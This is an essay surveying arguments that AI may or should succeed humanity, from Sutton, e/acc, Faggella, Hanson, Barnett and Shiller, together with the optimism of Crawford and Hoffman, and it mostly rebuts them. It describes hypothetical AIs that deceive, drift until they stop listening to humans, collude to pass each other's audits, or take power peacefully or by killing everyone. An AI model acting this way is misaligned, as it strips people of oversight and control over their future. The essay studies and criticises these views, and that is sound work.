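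Hendrycks concludes that humanity could lose control of its future, but he doesn't treat this as settled. He proposes designing AI systems with better motivations, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. Hendrycks and Sutton both expect competition to favour AI over people, but they differ in their predictions as well as their values. Hendrycks expects the winning AIs to be deceitful and indifferent to humans, and Sutton might be less optimistic if he expected that too.

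### Sutton's reasons for calling it good

Sutton gives Patel several reasons to "think positively" about succession. The simplest is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves, and creating intelligence would mean they had succeeded. That is a good reason to be proud of the discovery, but many nuclear physicists have found that people can be proud of a discovery without wanting to live with everything others build from it.

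He then asks Patel to set aside his human perspective and consider the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets and planets gave rise to life. Living things are replicators, which make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Parents can have an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. Now people are starting to design intelligent beings, which will design others. Because the designers understand what they are making, they can change it in new ways and more quickly. Sutton calls this one of the four great stages of the universe and thinks people should be proud to bring it about.

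This shows the order in which things came, but not that each stage was better than the one before. If a dying star destroyed every inhabited planet, that would come later still, and nobody would call it progress. Sutton's excitement also depends on researchers understanding the minds they build. If they train enormous systems and then struggle to work out what goals those systems have, they will be much more like the parents in his example than he suggests. Patel raises this worry when he talks about entities "we don't fully understand" gaining so much power so fast.

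Sutton also says that people can choose whether to think of AIs as humanity's offspring or as something alien. Patel replies that being related to one's successors isn't enough, because Nazis were human and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton answers that most people have little influence anyway. They don't control atom bombs or nation states, and as a citizen he often feels that nation states are out of control.

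He is right that most people have very little power. But their rulers are mortal, depend on other people to work and fight for them, and sometimes lose elections or revolutions, so the victims of a tyranny or their children can take power back. A permanent transfer of power to AI would remove that chance. Someone unhappy that most people have no say in important decisions would more naturally want to share power widely than to ensure that no human ever has any.

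Sutton suggests that people's feelings about succession depend a lot on how they feel about the present. He thinks the current state of the world is "pretty bad" and that humanity's record is far from perfect, so he is open to change. Patel answers that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that someone in Russia in the 1900s could reasonably have been fed up with the tsar and still have wanted to know what the change would be before supporting it.

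Sutton agrees that people should try to make the future good, but he wants them to accept that their control is limited and not to feel entitled to a good future because "we are here first". He asks how much control one species on one planet should have. He recommends that people work on their own lives and families, where they have much more control. He thinks it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, because other people will want something different and this will lead to conflict.

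This advice bears on the values explanation because it favours individual agency and gives up much collective agency. But Sutton's rule against imposing a future on others counts against building a successor too. If a laboratory creates something that takes over the world, it has imposed its choice on eight billion people without asking most of them, which is much more aggressive than objecting to it.

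Patel finally suggests that people could give AIs good values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, without planning the whole future in detail. Sutton asks whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel doesn't think so, but says that parents teach their children to be decent without first settling what true morality is. Sutton accepts this and adds that any change should be voluntary, which he calls "a very important point". This requirement doesn't fit well with his opening premise that no organisation speaks for humanity. If that premise is true, no organisation can agree to succession on humanity's behalf, and billions of people are unlikely to agree unanimously.

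Sutton sounded less concerned about consent in an October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the passage in which the reporter asks whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." Most humanists could agree with that, because they value people's lives rather than the molecule, but it doesn't explain why killing everybody would be acceptable.

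### Effective accelerationism

An anonymous Twitter account called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Its owner later turned out to be the physicist Guillaume Verdon. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points they said they had put together quickly.

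Beff Jezos and bayeslord start with thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Free energy is energy that can do useful work, and entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter with a steady supply of energy from outside tends to rearrange itself into forms that are good at absorbing and dissipating it. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. In their account, life reproduces because living things do this, and a larger number of them does it faster. Intelligence lets an organism notice patterns that lead it to resources. They regard companies and states as larger organisms made up of many people, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to the organisations most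 useful to civilisation.

They also use this theory to argue against regulation. Fisher's theorem, a result in evolutionary biology, relates how fast a population's average fitness rises to how much its members vary in fitness. Regulators reduce variety, so on this account they slow adaptation. Regulators also have to use simple models of a complicated society, and one corrupt or mistaken official at the top can do damage at every level below. The two authors think it is better to find out through the market what a new technology is good for.

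Their argument for succession follows from their view of life as one way among others to use energy. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that they don't care whether minds are biological. Beff Jezos and some others in the movement call themselves post-humanists. They believe that consciousness must move into non-biological bodies to spread to the stars, and that working on the technology for this is one of the best things anyone can do. They compare people who insist on the human form to the astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe. They add that we wouldn't exist if every species among our ancestors had feared its own offshoots.

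The physics doesn't show as much as they claim. One of the results they cite is the Crooks relation, which compares how likely a process is to happen with how likely it is to happen in reverse:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(W/kT)

Here W is the energy the process wastes, T is the temperature and k is a constant. A process that wastes a lot of energy almost never runs backwards. But this compares a process with its own reverse. We can't use it to judge which of two different futures is more likely, because both may be nearly impossible to reverse and one may start more easily. Fisher's theorem doesn't help either, since "fitness" in biology means success at leaving offspring, and a deadly virus can be very fit.

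Even if the universe did favour energy-hungry civilisations, people would need a reason to help it along. Someone commenting under the notes imagines a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because it is "the will of the universe" for her to die, so that her nutrients can feed newer living things. The woman has no reason to go along with this, even if he is right about the chemistry. It is also not clear that e/acc's supporters want what their theory recommends. The Sun turns vastly more free energy into entropy than humanity does, but they don't think it is more valuable than we are. Elsewhere in the notes they write of converting free energy into "utility", which is more appealing than entropy, but utility has to benefit someone, and they don't say whom.

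They do seem to care whether their successors are conscious. They tell critics not to worry about "zombies", very intelligent machines with no inner experience, arguing that conscious minds will have an evolutionary advantage. In their view, consciousness appears once intelligence is large and complex enough, much as water freezes once it is cold enough. They offer no evidence for this. If they are wrong, the competition they want to speed up could replace every conscious being on Earth with machines that feel nothing. So their calm about the end of biological humanity depends on this forecast as well as on their values.

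### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs the market research company Emerj, thinks a successor must deserve to replace humanity. He calls the kind of AI he hopes for a "worthy successor", and TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports an interview with him about the idea. The AI must be more capable and intelligent than people, but his main concern is moral value. He told the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by Futurism, that the "eternal locus of all moral value" won't be a creature with opposable thumbs.

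In a talk in New York in September 2025, he described consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value, as a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Humanity carries the flame for now, but an AI might carry it much further, and might have kinds of experience and create kinds of value that people can't imagine. He therefore thinks a worthy successor must be conscious and able to spread and enrich conscious life well beyond what humans could do. By this standard, a machine that felt nothing wouldn't be worthy even if it cured every disease and settled the galaxy, and neither would a conscious machine that could achieve no more than people do.

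Faggella therefore rejects many of the successors that a race to build AI might produce. He can agree with Hendrycks that the winners of such a race might be terrible and still want a successor to replace humanity eventually.

It is hard to know whether an AI meets the standard. Scientists don't agree on what makes a brain conscious, so they can't reliably test a machine for consciousness. An AI that had learned from human writing could describe joys and sorrows beautifully without having any. If people handed over the future to such an AI by mistake, no conscious beings would be left, which is as bad an outcome by Faggella's standard as by anyone's. Anyone who shares his values therefore has strong reasons to keep humans in charge until the science is much better, and that might take a very long time.

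The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, has a similar concern. He notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them. He would also be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly many distinct individuals. Current AI may meet this condition, since millions of copies of a model can run at once, but he is unsure whether they would be more like a nation or a hive mind. He also wants art, science, philosophy and curiosity to survive. Some of these might survive under almost any AI. Even an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would study physics to build better paperclip machines, but it might never have any use for music. Alexander wants a successor rather like us, whereas Faggella hopes for one we can't imagine.

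In The Trajectory's interview *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the astronomer Martin Rees told Faggella that humanity is a stepping stone to minds that will design their own successors. The case for stepping aside depends on those minds being conscious. For Rees, the tragedy would be wasting the chance of a far more diverse future, rather than losing our species.

A writer at Futurism objects that successionists treat humanity as expendable while assuming that conscious beings are important. Successionists could reply that people are important but that their successors might be more so. But if consciousness is what matters, losing billions of human lives would be a great loss, and there ought to be a good reason for it. Space is large enough for AIs to spread consciousness through other galaxies while people keep the Earth, or at least a say in what happens to it. I also find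 it hard to see why an AI that was our moral superior would want us gone. If it killed everyone to get their land and energy, I would take that as evidence that it wasn't a worthy successor.

A successor can also be a last resort. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them from extinction. But if climate change or an incurable virus brought humanity close to extinction anyway, they think it could be useful to consider a successor able to preserve humanity's value and pass it on. Crawford could accept much of this. If no one could be saved, he would lose nothing by leaving a successor, though his standard wouldn't give the successor's own life any value.

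### The 2025 symposium

Faggella gave his New York talk at an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel describes the event in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), a Vox article that also calls for a new humanism. The organisers let her in on condition that she name only the keynote speakers when quoting people.

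Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Faggella said it would be silly to try to preserve the human species as it is, and the audience applauded loudly. Afterwards, he and a couple of dozen others discussed the end of humanity over drinks.

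Samuel reports in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, the shorter version of her article, that the guests included people from the AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that directly influence US policy on AI. She concludes that successionism is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. Her evidence shows that influential people are interested in it, but not how many of them agree with it. Carson attended and plainly disagreed, and people who accept an invitation to such an event are unlikely to be typical of the industry.

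Samuel also lists prominent people who have been friendly to e/acc. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen included e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Verdon online that "you cannot outaccelerate me". Altman's boast about speed is no evidence of whether he would welcome the replacement of humanity. The other examples are weak evidence of support for it, because people can like e/acc's hostility to regulation without caring about its views on the biological substrate.

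*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests why such ideas appeal to people who build AI. Many of them believe their work could be disastrous, and the closer they are to it, the more uncomfortable this is. They want a story in which they are heroes on the right side of history and the future will be good. Successionism provides one, as do more common stories, such as that it is better for the good guys to build AI first or that the risk isn't very high. This may well be why some people find successionism attractive, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. People who think AI is safe have the same motive for believing it, and we would still have to look at their arguments.

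## The case for accepting AIs as descendants if the change is peaceful

Faggella and the founders of e/acc want something to take humanity's place. A milder view is that humans could lose their power over the world without anyone having done wrong, much as each generation loses its power to the next. People who hold this view needn't look forward to the change or work to bring it about. They think that if AI systems gain influence lawfully, without robbing or killing anyone, humans have no right to complain about no longer being in charge.

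A shopkeeper can wish his shop were still the busiest in town and accept that the owner of the new shop across the road did nothing wrong by attracting his customers. Wanting the new shop to drive him out of business would be a different view, closer to Faggella's. The milder view also depends heavily on how the change happens, since the shopkeeper could rightly complain if the new shop's owner had burned his shop down.

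### Hanson's argument that AIs are descendants

Robin Hanson, an economist and futurist who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, argued in the blog post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) that people were always going to lose control of the future, with or without AI. He assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, that they have changed over the last 100,000 years at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right, our descendants will soon have values and habits very different from ours. AI researchers call a system "unaligned" when its goals differ from its makers' goals, and in that sense our human descendants would be unaligned too.

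If a decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years do now, people could live to share the world with strange and more powerful successors. Hanson compares this with the scenario that frightens people most, in which one AI suddenly improves itself, conquers the world and kills everyone. That AI would be made of metal and mathematics instead of flesh, but he doubts that this matters much. The change would also be much faster, which he finds implausible. And a single AI would be less likely than a whole world of different minds to respect the property of the people it had overtaken. A reader objected that Hanson had left out an important difference, that all the humans die in the single-AI scenario.

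Later that year, in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson claimed that future AIs will "literally" be our descendants. He uses "genes" to mean whatever in a person shapes how they and their descendants behave. These were mostly in DNA for billions of years, but he argues that most human "genes" have been in culture for at least the last ten thousand years. People are giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty because they want AIs to share their world. Those AIs will help build better ones and pass these tendencies on to them. Natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, even very different ones, so Hanson thinks fighting AIs because they are strange would be an evolutionary mistake.

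He compares stopping AI with forbidding anyone to leave Earth. Space is so much bigger than Earth that people who settled there would eventually dominate, and they might kill everyone who stayed behind. But nobody lives there yet, so the settlers would be some of our own descendants rather than a rival group to fear.

The space settlers are a persuasive example because they would be descendants in the ordinary biological sense. Hanson reaches the same conclusion about AIs only by widening "genes" to include culture, and that definition counts some odd cases as descendants. If neighbours murdered a family's children and raised their own on the family's songs, laws and jokes, much of what the family would have passed on would survive, but the parents wouldn't feel that they had descendants. Natural selection also can't settle what people should want, since it can favour a man who abandons one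 family to start three more, and that doesn't make him admirable.

Hanson also thinks that most people would have voted against most of the changes behind modern life if they had understood what was coming, so progress may have depended partly on their ignorance. But the people who now call those changes good were shaped by them. A medieval monk who saw a modern city might admire the hospitals and still grieve that so few people prayed. Similarly, AIs would probably approve of a world that suited them, but we couldn't judge from their approval whether we should want it.

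*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a later post, applies the same thought to people who expect AI to kill everyone. They reason that nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is far more powerful, just as it would have been very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. The post objects that this reasoning would condemn any descendants who change, not only AIs. The objection may be right, but someone who accepts it might either stop worrying about AI or start worrying about her human descendants too, and want some say over how far and how fast their values change.

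### How far AIs resemble children

In some respects, AI developers shape their systems more closely than parents shape their children. A company can test an AI thousands of times and return to an earlier version if it dislikes the result, which no parent can do. Hanson relies on this testing when he says that an AI's sudden turn to murder would be a radical change. But babies are normally born with a capacity for affection that upbringing builds on, while developers have to hope that training produces something equivalent. Parents also hand over power slowly, and if a child grows up violent, other adults can restrain him. If AIs had overtaken everyone, nobody could restrain them.

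Children also share their parents' nature. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* presents an exchange on this point between Hanson and a critic called Katja. Katja thinks people's instrumental values, the things they want as a means to something else, change a great deal, while core values such as experiencing happiness stay much the same. She adds that an AI could have any values, but humans perhaps couldn't, because they are a particular kind of animal. Hanson replies that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that anthropology shows how varied human values can be.

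Both of them have evidence on their side. A modern reader of the *Iliad* may find its warriors' ideas about honour and slaves appalling, but still understands why Achilles weeps for his dead friend. Human values have changed a lot in three thousand years without becoming unintelligible. Hanson could answer that the past is a poor guide if change becomes fifty times faster, particularly if people start to alter their own brains. But that would reduce the difference between human children and AIs by making the children more alien, which is unlikely to make anyone feel better about the AIs.

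*Why I Am Not a Successionist* rests on a preference for one's own kind, like the preference for relatives over strangers with similar traits. It concedes that a definition of value that only biological humans could meet would be hard to justify. Hanson tries to answer this preference by arguing that AIs are family. Whether his argument works depends on whether culture is enough to make someone family. Most people's feelings about adopted children suggest that it can be, at least when the family has raised the child.

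Children and AIs are harder to compare on consent. People don't need the rest of the world's permission to have a baby. The baby joins society on the same terms as everyone else, with one body and eventually one vote, and takes twenty years to become a competitor. A company could make a million copies of an AI in an afternoon. If those AIs inherited the world, the company would have given everyone else descendants they never wanted and had no part in raising.

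Comparing AIs to our children also implies that we have duties towards them. If AIs really are our children, much of the AI industry would have to justify owning them, renting them out and deleting the ones that disappoint, because parents may not treat children this way. Hanson would at least be consistent on this point, since he wants to free our artificial descendants to choose what they become.

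Human children normally take over as their parents age. Hanson admits that in a faster world successors might displace people who are still alive. He hopes those people could retire and live off their investments, though he says this is far from assured. Retirement works today partly because the young expect to be old themselves, so a worker who votes to cut pensions is voting to cut his own. AIs will never turn into elderly humans, so they wouldn't have this reason to be kind to retired humans. They might have a similar reason if they expected better AIs to overtake them and wanted to establish a custom of treating the obsolete decently. That reason counts for something, but relying on it would put the whole human species at risk.

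The philosopher John Danaher is more interested in what the parents gain. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, he argues that creating artificial offspring could give our lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would carry on in the universe after our deaths. This is a good reason to create them but not to hand the world over to them, since parents can get a great deal of meaning from their children without giving them everything they own.

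### Barnett's argument for peaceful disempowerment

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating labour, argues that the rise of AIs could be good from an impartial standpoint, one that gives equal weight to everyone's interests. His argument doesn't depend on AIs being our descendants. He made it in January 2025 in a comment on a forum post, Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

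Barnett begins with the aristocracy, which lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution. Most people don't think this was bad, and he gives two reasons. Wealth isn't fixed, so an individual aristocrat could do well while his class declined. Industry also made most other people better off, and their gains mattered too. Humans could be in a similar position. AIs with their own goals might trade with people to the benefit of both, and if AIs have moral status, their gains count too. Barnett thinks the boundary between biological and silicon minds is arbitrary, and that a boundary between minds that can feel and minds that can't would be easier to defend. People let their children pursue their own goals by peaceful and lawful means, and he would give AI agents the same freedom.

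He expects humans in such a world to live as retired people do now, on savings, investments and government support. Humans would be much weaker than the AIs, but every individual is already much weaker than the rest of society combined. Most people don't live in fear of everybody else, because the law protects them.

In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett complained that "disempowerment" is vague because it could describe a world in which humans receive less than 1% of all income but have a high standard of living. If the world economy grew a thousandfold, for example, and humans kept 1% of it, they would have ten times as much as today. But people can have a high income without having power, as the inhabitants of Collier's nature preserve might.

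Barnett's account of how a transition to AI could go wrong makes a peaceful start less reassuring. In 2023 he imagined AIs doing more and more of the work until humans retired, keeping their official titles but giving up all real power. The AIs' values would then drift until they decided to stop listening to humans, an outcome he called very bad. He has since said he should have distinguished violent disempowerment, which he thinks is wrong, from a voluntary transfer through law and trade, which he thinks is probably good or at least neutral. But both begin the same way, so people who gave up power voluntarily might not learn which was happening until they could no longer take it back.

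Barnett also gives great weight to people who are alive now. He expects faster AI development to produce medical breakthroughs that could save billions of lives, and he thinks this justifies accepting a low risk of a violent takeover. About 60 million people die each year. As a rough calculation, suppose AI medicine could have saved half of those who died during a ten-year delay, or about 300 million people. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by about four percentage points. Barnett thinks a pause wouldn't meaningfully reduce that chance, so on this point he and his critics disagree about how much a pause would help.

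The medical benefits are a better argument for building AI quickly than for letting it take power. A drug helps a patient just as much whether or not the AI that designed it can own land. Barnett would have to show that AIs under human control would discover much less. Aguirre denies this in his case for AI tools.

Barnett values agency enough to want to respect it in machines, so his position doesn't fit the simplest form of the values explanation, on which the calm optimists don't value agency. But he doesn't seem to value, as an end in itself, humanity's collective power to steer the future.

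### Whether humans would be like aristocrats

Barnett adapted his comparison from the essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which uses it as a warning. If people lived off their investments while AIs did the work, they would in effect be an aristocracy living off a far more productive population. Landowning aristocrats dominated most of history, but within 100 to 200 years of industrialisation they were minor players at best, and in some countries they lost their position violently. Countries where they kept control tended to stay poor, and industrialised countries outcompeted them. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the longer paper behind Kulveit's post, drew a similar lesson in an interview with Robert Wiblin, saying that English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but still missed most of the new wealth.

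Many aristocrats stayed comfortable through this change, for reasons that may not apply to humans among AIs. An aristocrat whose rents collapsed could take a job, because the new economy still needed human workers. He could marry a manufacturer's daughter, and their children would belong to both classes. The same laws protected his property and the manufacturer's, so both men wanted the courts to uphold them. In Barnett's scenario, AIs do almost all work better than people can, so most humans would have little to offer except the property they already owned.

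Barnett agrees that it would be bad if AIs left a large fraction of humans destitute. He thinks this is unlikely because there will be so much wealth that dividends, welfare, charity and jobs for which customers prefer a human should easily support everyone. His critics doubt that humans could keep what they had. AIs would probably manage capital better, so their share of wealth would keep growing, and they could lawfully buy the farmland and water that people depend on. Even if people had ten times today's income, AIs with ten thousand times as much as them could outbid them for these resources.

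The law might not help either, since it protects the weak only when those with power want it to. An ordinary person is safe among stronger neighbours because those neighbours also need the law to protect them from one another. AIs might likewise want secure property and enforceable contracts for their own dealings. But they could agree on rules that protected only AIs, as slave-owning societies protected the property of citizens and treated other people as part of that property.

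The comparison has another weakness. People are glad that the aristocracy declined mainly because millions of peasants and workers gained from it. If AIs feel nothing, no one gains as the peasants did, and humans simply lose power to their own machines. Even if AIs can feel, the kind Barnett has in mind don't exist yet, whereas the peasants already existed and the aristocrats were oppressing them. Humans who decide not to create a population of independent AIs aren't oppressing anyone. Barnett's argument is stronger once such AIs exist, which is a good reason to think hard before making them.

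He also relies on the change being voluntary. But people can consent to every step of a process without consenting to where it leads. Shoppers drive to the supermarket because it is cheaper, and ten years later the town centre has no grocer, which few of them wanted and nobody voted for. People might hand over power to AI in the same way, though most would have refused the whole arrangement if they had known about it at the start.

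Even a well-informed vote for a permanent handover would bind children who had no say in it. John Stuart Mill argued that a person can't use his freedom to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that makes his choices worth respecting. Someone who agrees with Mill could reject even a lawful and unanimous handover, but she would need a reason to think that humanity's power over its future is like a person's freedom. Barnett could reply that a comfortable citizen of an AI-run world isn't a slave.

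A peaceful transfer could also turn out badly by everyone's standards. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* grants that succession doesn't have to mean doom, but argues that a good outcome would be very hard to arrange, especially if people lose control without intending to. If the change happens without anyone deciding on it as a whole, nobody will have checked what the AIs will do with their power.

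### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller goes much further, arguing in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that humanity should peacefully arrange its own extinction to make room for artificial beings with better lives.

Shiller assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, unreasonable desires and bodies that wear out. He then asks what each generation owes to later ones. Most people think it wrong to gain a little now if doing so makes the future much worse, for instance by warming the climate. This is hard to explain by pointing to victims, because our choices affect who gets born, and the people who suffer from the warming might never have existed without it. Philosophers call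 this the non-identity problem. If the wrong isn't done to particular people, Shiller thinks it must lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. It follows that we should also be willing to choose a future with much more well-being when we would give up comparatively little, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle.

Land, energy and materials are limited, and Shiller argues that artificial beings could use them to live better lives than humans do. Once that is possible, he thinks beneficence favours having artificial children. He rules out forcing this on living people, and nobody would have to commit suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have one another and their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, and says only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent"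 thing to do.

Shiller answers three objections. The first is that imperfection gives human life its depth. He replies that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had exactly the right amount of misery, and that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections were good for them. The second is that we should improve humans rather than replace them. He thinks starting afresh will probably be easier, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. The third is that humans add diversity to the world. He replies that artificial beings could be more varied than we are, and that a token number of people could live on in small communities.

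Shiller recognises that some readers will treat the conclusion as proof that one of his assumptions is false. An assumption about consciousness is an obvious candidate. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on Lavazza and Vilaça, asks how many of us would accept extra years of life as unaware sleepwalkers, even if we gained encyclopaedic knowledge. Few would, and a planet of such beings doesn't seem a better use of land and energy than people. But Shiller points out that this doesn't settle the moral question, because someone might one day show that the machines are conscious.

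The Future Beneficence Principle has a problem that better science wouldn't remove. Suppose one human population were much happier than another and used fewer resources. The principle would seem to imply that the less happy people should stop having children, voluntarily and in comfort, so that the happier ones could fill their land. Most people would find this repugnant, and would say that the less happy group had every right to continue and that others should help it flourish. If that is right, who should inherit a place can't depend only on how much well-being the place would support. Shiller compares attachment to one's species with racial bias, but his own principle would seem to imply here that a people should die out because another is happier and uses less.

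He also assumes that extinction could do comparatively little harm to the living. The harms he considers are mainly loneliness and despair. He doesn't count humanity's loss of power over its own future, which someone who valued agency for its own sake would regard as an enormous harm.

In *'Humanity'*, a paper in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that whether to accept Shiller's conclusion depends on what people mean by "humanity". If the word means only the living members of our species, humanity would survive a virus that destroyed everyone's ability to reason. Yet most people would say that something essential had ended, which suggests that they care about human abilities, achievements and flourishing. If those are all that matter, conscious machines could carry them on without us, and philosophers who define humanity this way have little reason to object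 to Shiller.

Finneron-Burns thinks that anyone who objects has to explain what is special about human bodies. She finds a possible explanation in Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. From the first point of view, it may not matter who writes symphonies, but we feel kinship with our own kind, and it matters to us that humans write them. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity would end if AIs replaced us, even if they could do everything we do, and the survival of intelligent life without humans would be no better than extinction.

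Her definition doesn't refute Shiller, who would call the feeling of kinship one of the biases he asks readers to set aside. But he also says that nobody should replace people against their wishes. If most people feel the kinship Finneron-Burns describes, his own condition would rule out replacing humanity, even if the feeling is a bias.

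## Optimists who expect people to stay in charge

Barnett and Shiller would accept a world in which people had given up their power, as long as nobody forced them to. Many other optimists haven't had to decide whether they would accept such a world, because they don't expect it. They think AI will make people richer and more capable, and that people will go on making the decisions. Crawford has worked out this forecast in the most detail and is also the frankest about how it could fail.

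### Crawford's board of directors

In his chapter on AI, Crawford expects people to move up into management as machines take over the work beneath them. A software engineer will lead a team of virtual engineers, and a writer will edit the drafts of virtual journalists. Once AI can do those management jobs, many more people will become chief executives. Few people suit that job today, but he thinks it will get much easier when the staff never quit, quarrel or lose heart. AI workers will also be cheap, so someone could start a business too small to support a human team. When AI can do the chief executive's job too, people will still own the companies and act as a board of directors, setting goals, explaining them to the managers and checking whether the managers meet them.

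Crawford expects each person to have a lot of help. A labourer's muscles deliver about 100 watts, and Americans use about 10 kilowatts of energy each, so it is as if every American had 100 servants working day and night. He then imagines adding 100 assistants for mental work, and works out when there would be enough computer chips to run them. He uses an estimate that a human brain does about a petaflop of computing, which is a million billion calculations per second. At the end of 2024, all the Nvidia chips in use could do about 3.9 million petaflops, and this total was doubling every ten months. He assumes that the United States has about 40% of the world's AI computing.

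Those figures give the US about 1.6 million brains' worth of computing at the end of 2024. Giving each of some 340 million people a hundred assistants would take 34 billion brains' worth, which is about 22,000 times as much, or between fourteen and fifteen doublings. At ten months per doubling, that takes twelve years, which gives his date of roughly 2037. The date depends more on the pace of doubling than on the brain estimate, which is very uncertain. If a brain did ten times as much computing as he assumes, the US would get there less than three years later, whereas if each doubling took twenty months, it would get there in about 2049.

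The calculation estimates how many assistants the chips could support, but not who would direct them. The 10 kilowatts include energy used by steelworks and airliners, so no ordinary American controls 100 servants' worth of energy. Similarly, the US could have 100 assistants per person while a few companies ran nearly all of them.

Crawford wants people to really direct the AIs by questioning their advice, checking facts for themselves and replacing an AI that performs badly with a different model. He also wants AIs to check one another. One could write a program and another could test it, or several could answer the same question and debate their answers in front of a panel of AI judges. This would be so cheap that people could check things they now take on trust, such as every reference in every published paper. But an AI might let a copy of itself pass an audit, or decline to report the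 copy's misconduct. To guard against such collusion, he wants many different models in use, because a single dominant model would be "a single point of failure".

He thinks there will be time to arrange all this. He expects AI to take decades to transform most of the economy, because people have to adapt it to each kind of work and rebuild their organisations around it.

He doesn't think a good outcome is automatic, however. His example is education, where he draws on the work of Wharton professor Ethan Mollick. Students who use ChatGPT for homework without guidance tend to let it do the work, so they learn less and do worse in exams. Studies in several countries have found that AI can help students learn a lot more when teachers guide them and the prompts are good. Crawford concludes that developers must design AI for people who want to learn, manage and govern. If they don't, he writes,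 we may well lose our power, "gradually, or suddenly".

So his hopefulness depends on a forecast that people will meet this condition, which is hard to meet because passive users are easier to please. A student with an essay due at midnight wants the essay, and a company that sells her a patient tutor may lose her to one that writes it for her. Schools can respond with exams that students must take without a chatbot, but adults take no exam on whether they still understand their own pension or their town's budget.

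### Hoffman and Andreessen

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, also calls his outlook techno-humanist. In *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, the introduction to his 2025 book *Superagency* with Greg Beato, he defines agency as people's ability to make choices and influence their lives. He wants technology to increase both individual and collective agency. He asks what will happen to human agency if AI becomes capable of replacing us entirely, and answers that people should get involved faster so that they can shape AI while it develops.

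One of Hoffman's reasons for hope is that people have usually been wrong to fear new technology. Critics thought the printing press would spread heresy and the car would destroy family life. In 1961 *Time* magazine reported that labour experts expected automation to keep adding to the "permanently unemployed", yet American unemployment was lower when Hoffman wrote than in 1961.

This forecast relies on past experience, which may be a poor guide if AI can do everything that people do. The number of horses in America kept rising until about 1915, even though steam engines had been around for two centuries, partly because railways needed horse-drawn carts to bring goods to the station. Then cars and tractors took over the rest of the horses' work, and most of the horses disappeared. Unlike horses, people own the machines and can vote, but the comparison fails only if they keep those advantages.

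Hoffman's other reason is that nobody can stop AI. He thinks armed countries with different beliefs will struggle to agree on limits, and that agreement gets harder as the technology gets more powerful. He also thinks a country that banned AI would only let other countries shape the future. He therefore recommends what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", releasing AI widely and correcting mistakes as they appear.

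If no one can stop AI, that is a reason to take part in its development, but not to be calm about the result. Sutton starts from nearly the same premise, that no one can make the whole world agree, and concludes that AI will succeed us. If Hoffman is right that countries can't agree to restrain a powerful technology, they may also be unable to agree on rules that keep people in charge of it. Iterative deployment works well for a product that hurts people visibly and can then be changed, as when carmakers added seat belts. It would do less against a gradual loss of power, such as Barnett's voluntary transfer, which people might notice only when they could no longer reverse it.

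Hoffman lists his investments and directorships, which include a seat on Microsoft's board, and admits that some readers will think they disqualify him. He replies that he invests in AI because he believes in it. That is quite possible, but it doesn't make his arguments any stronger or weaker.

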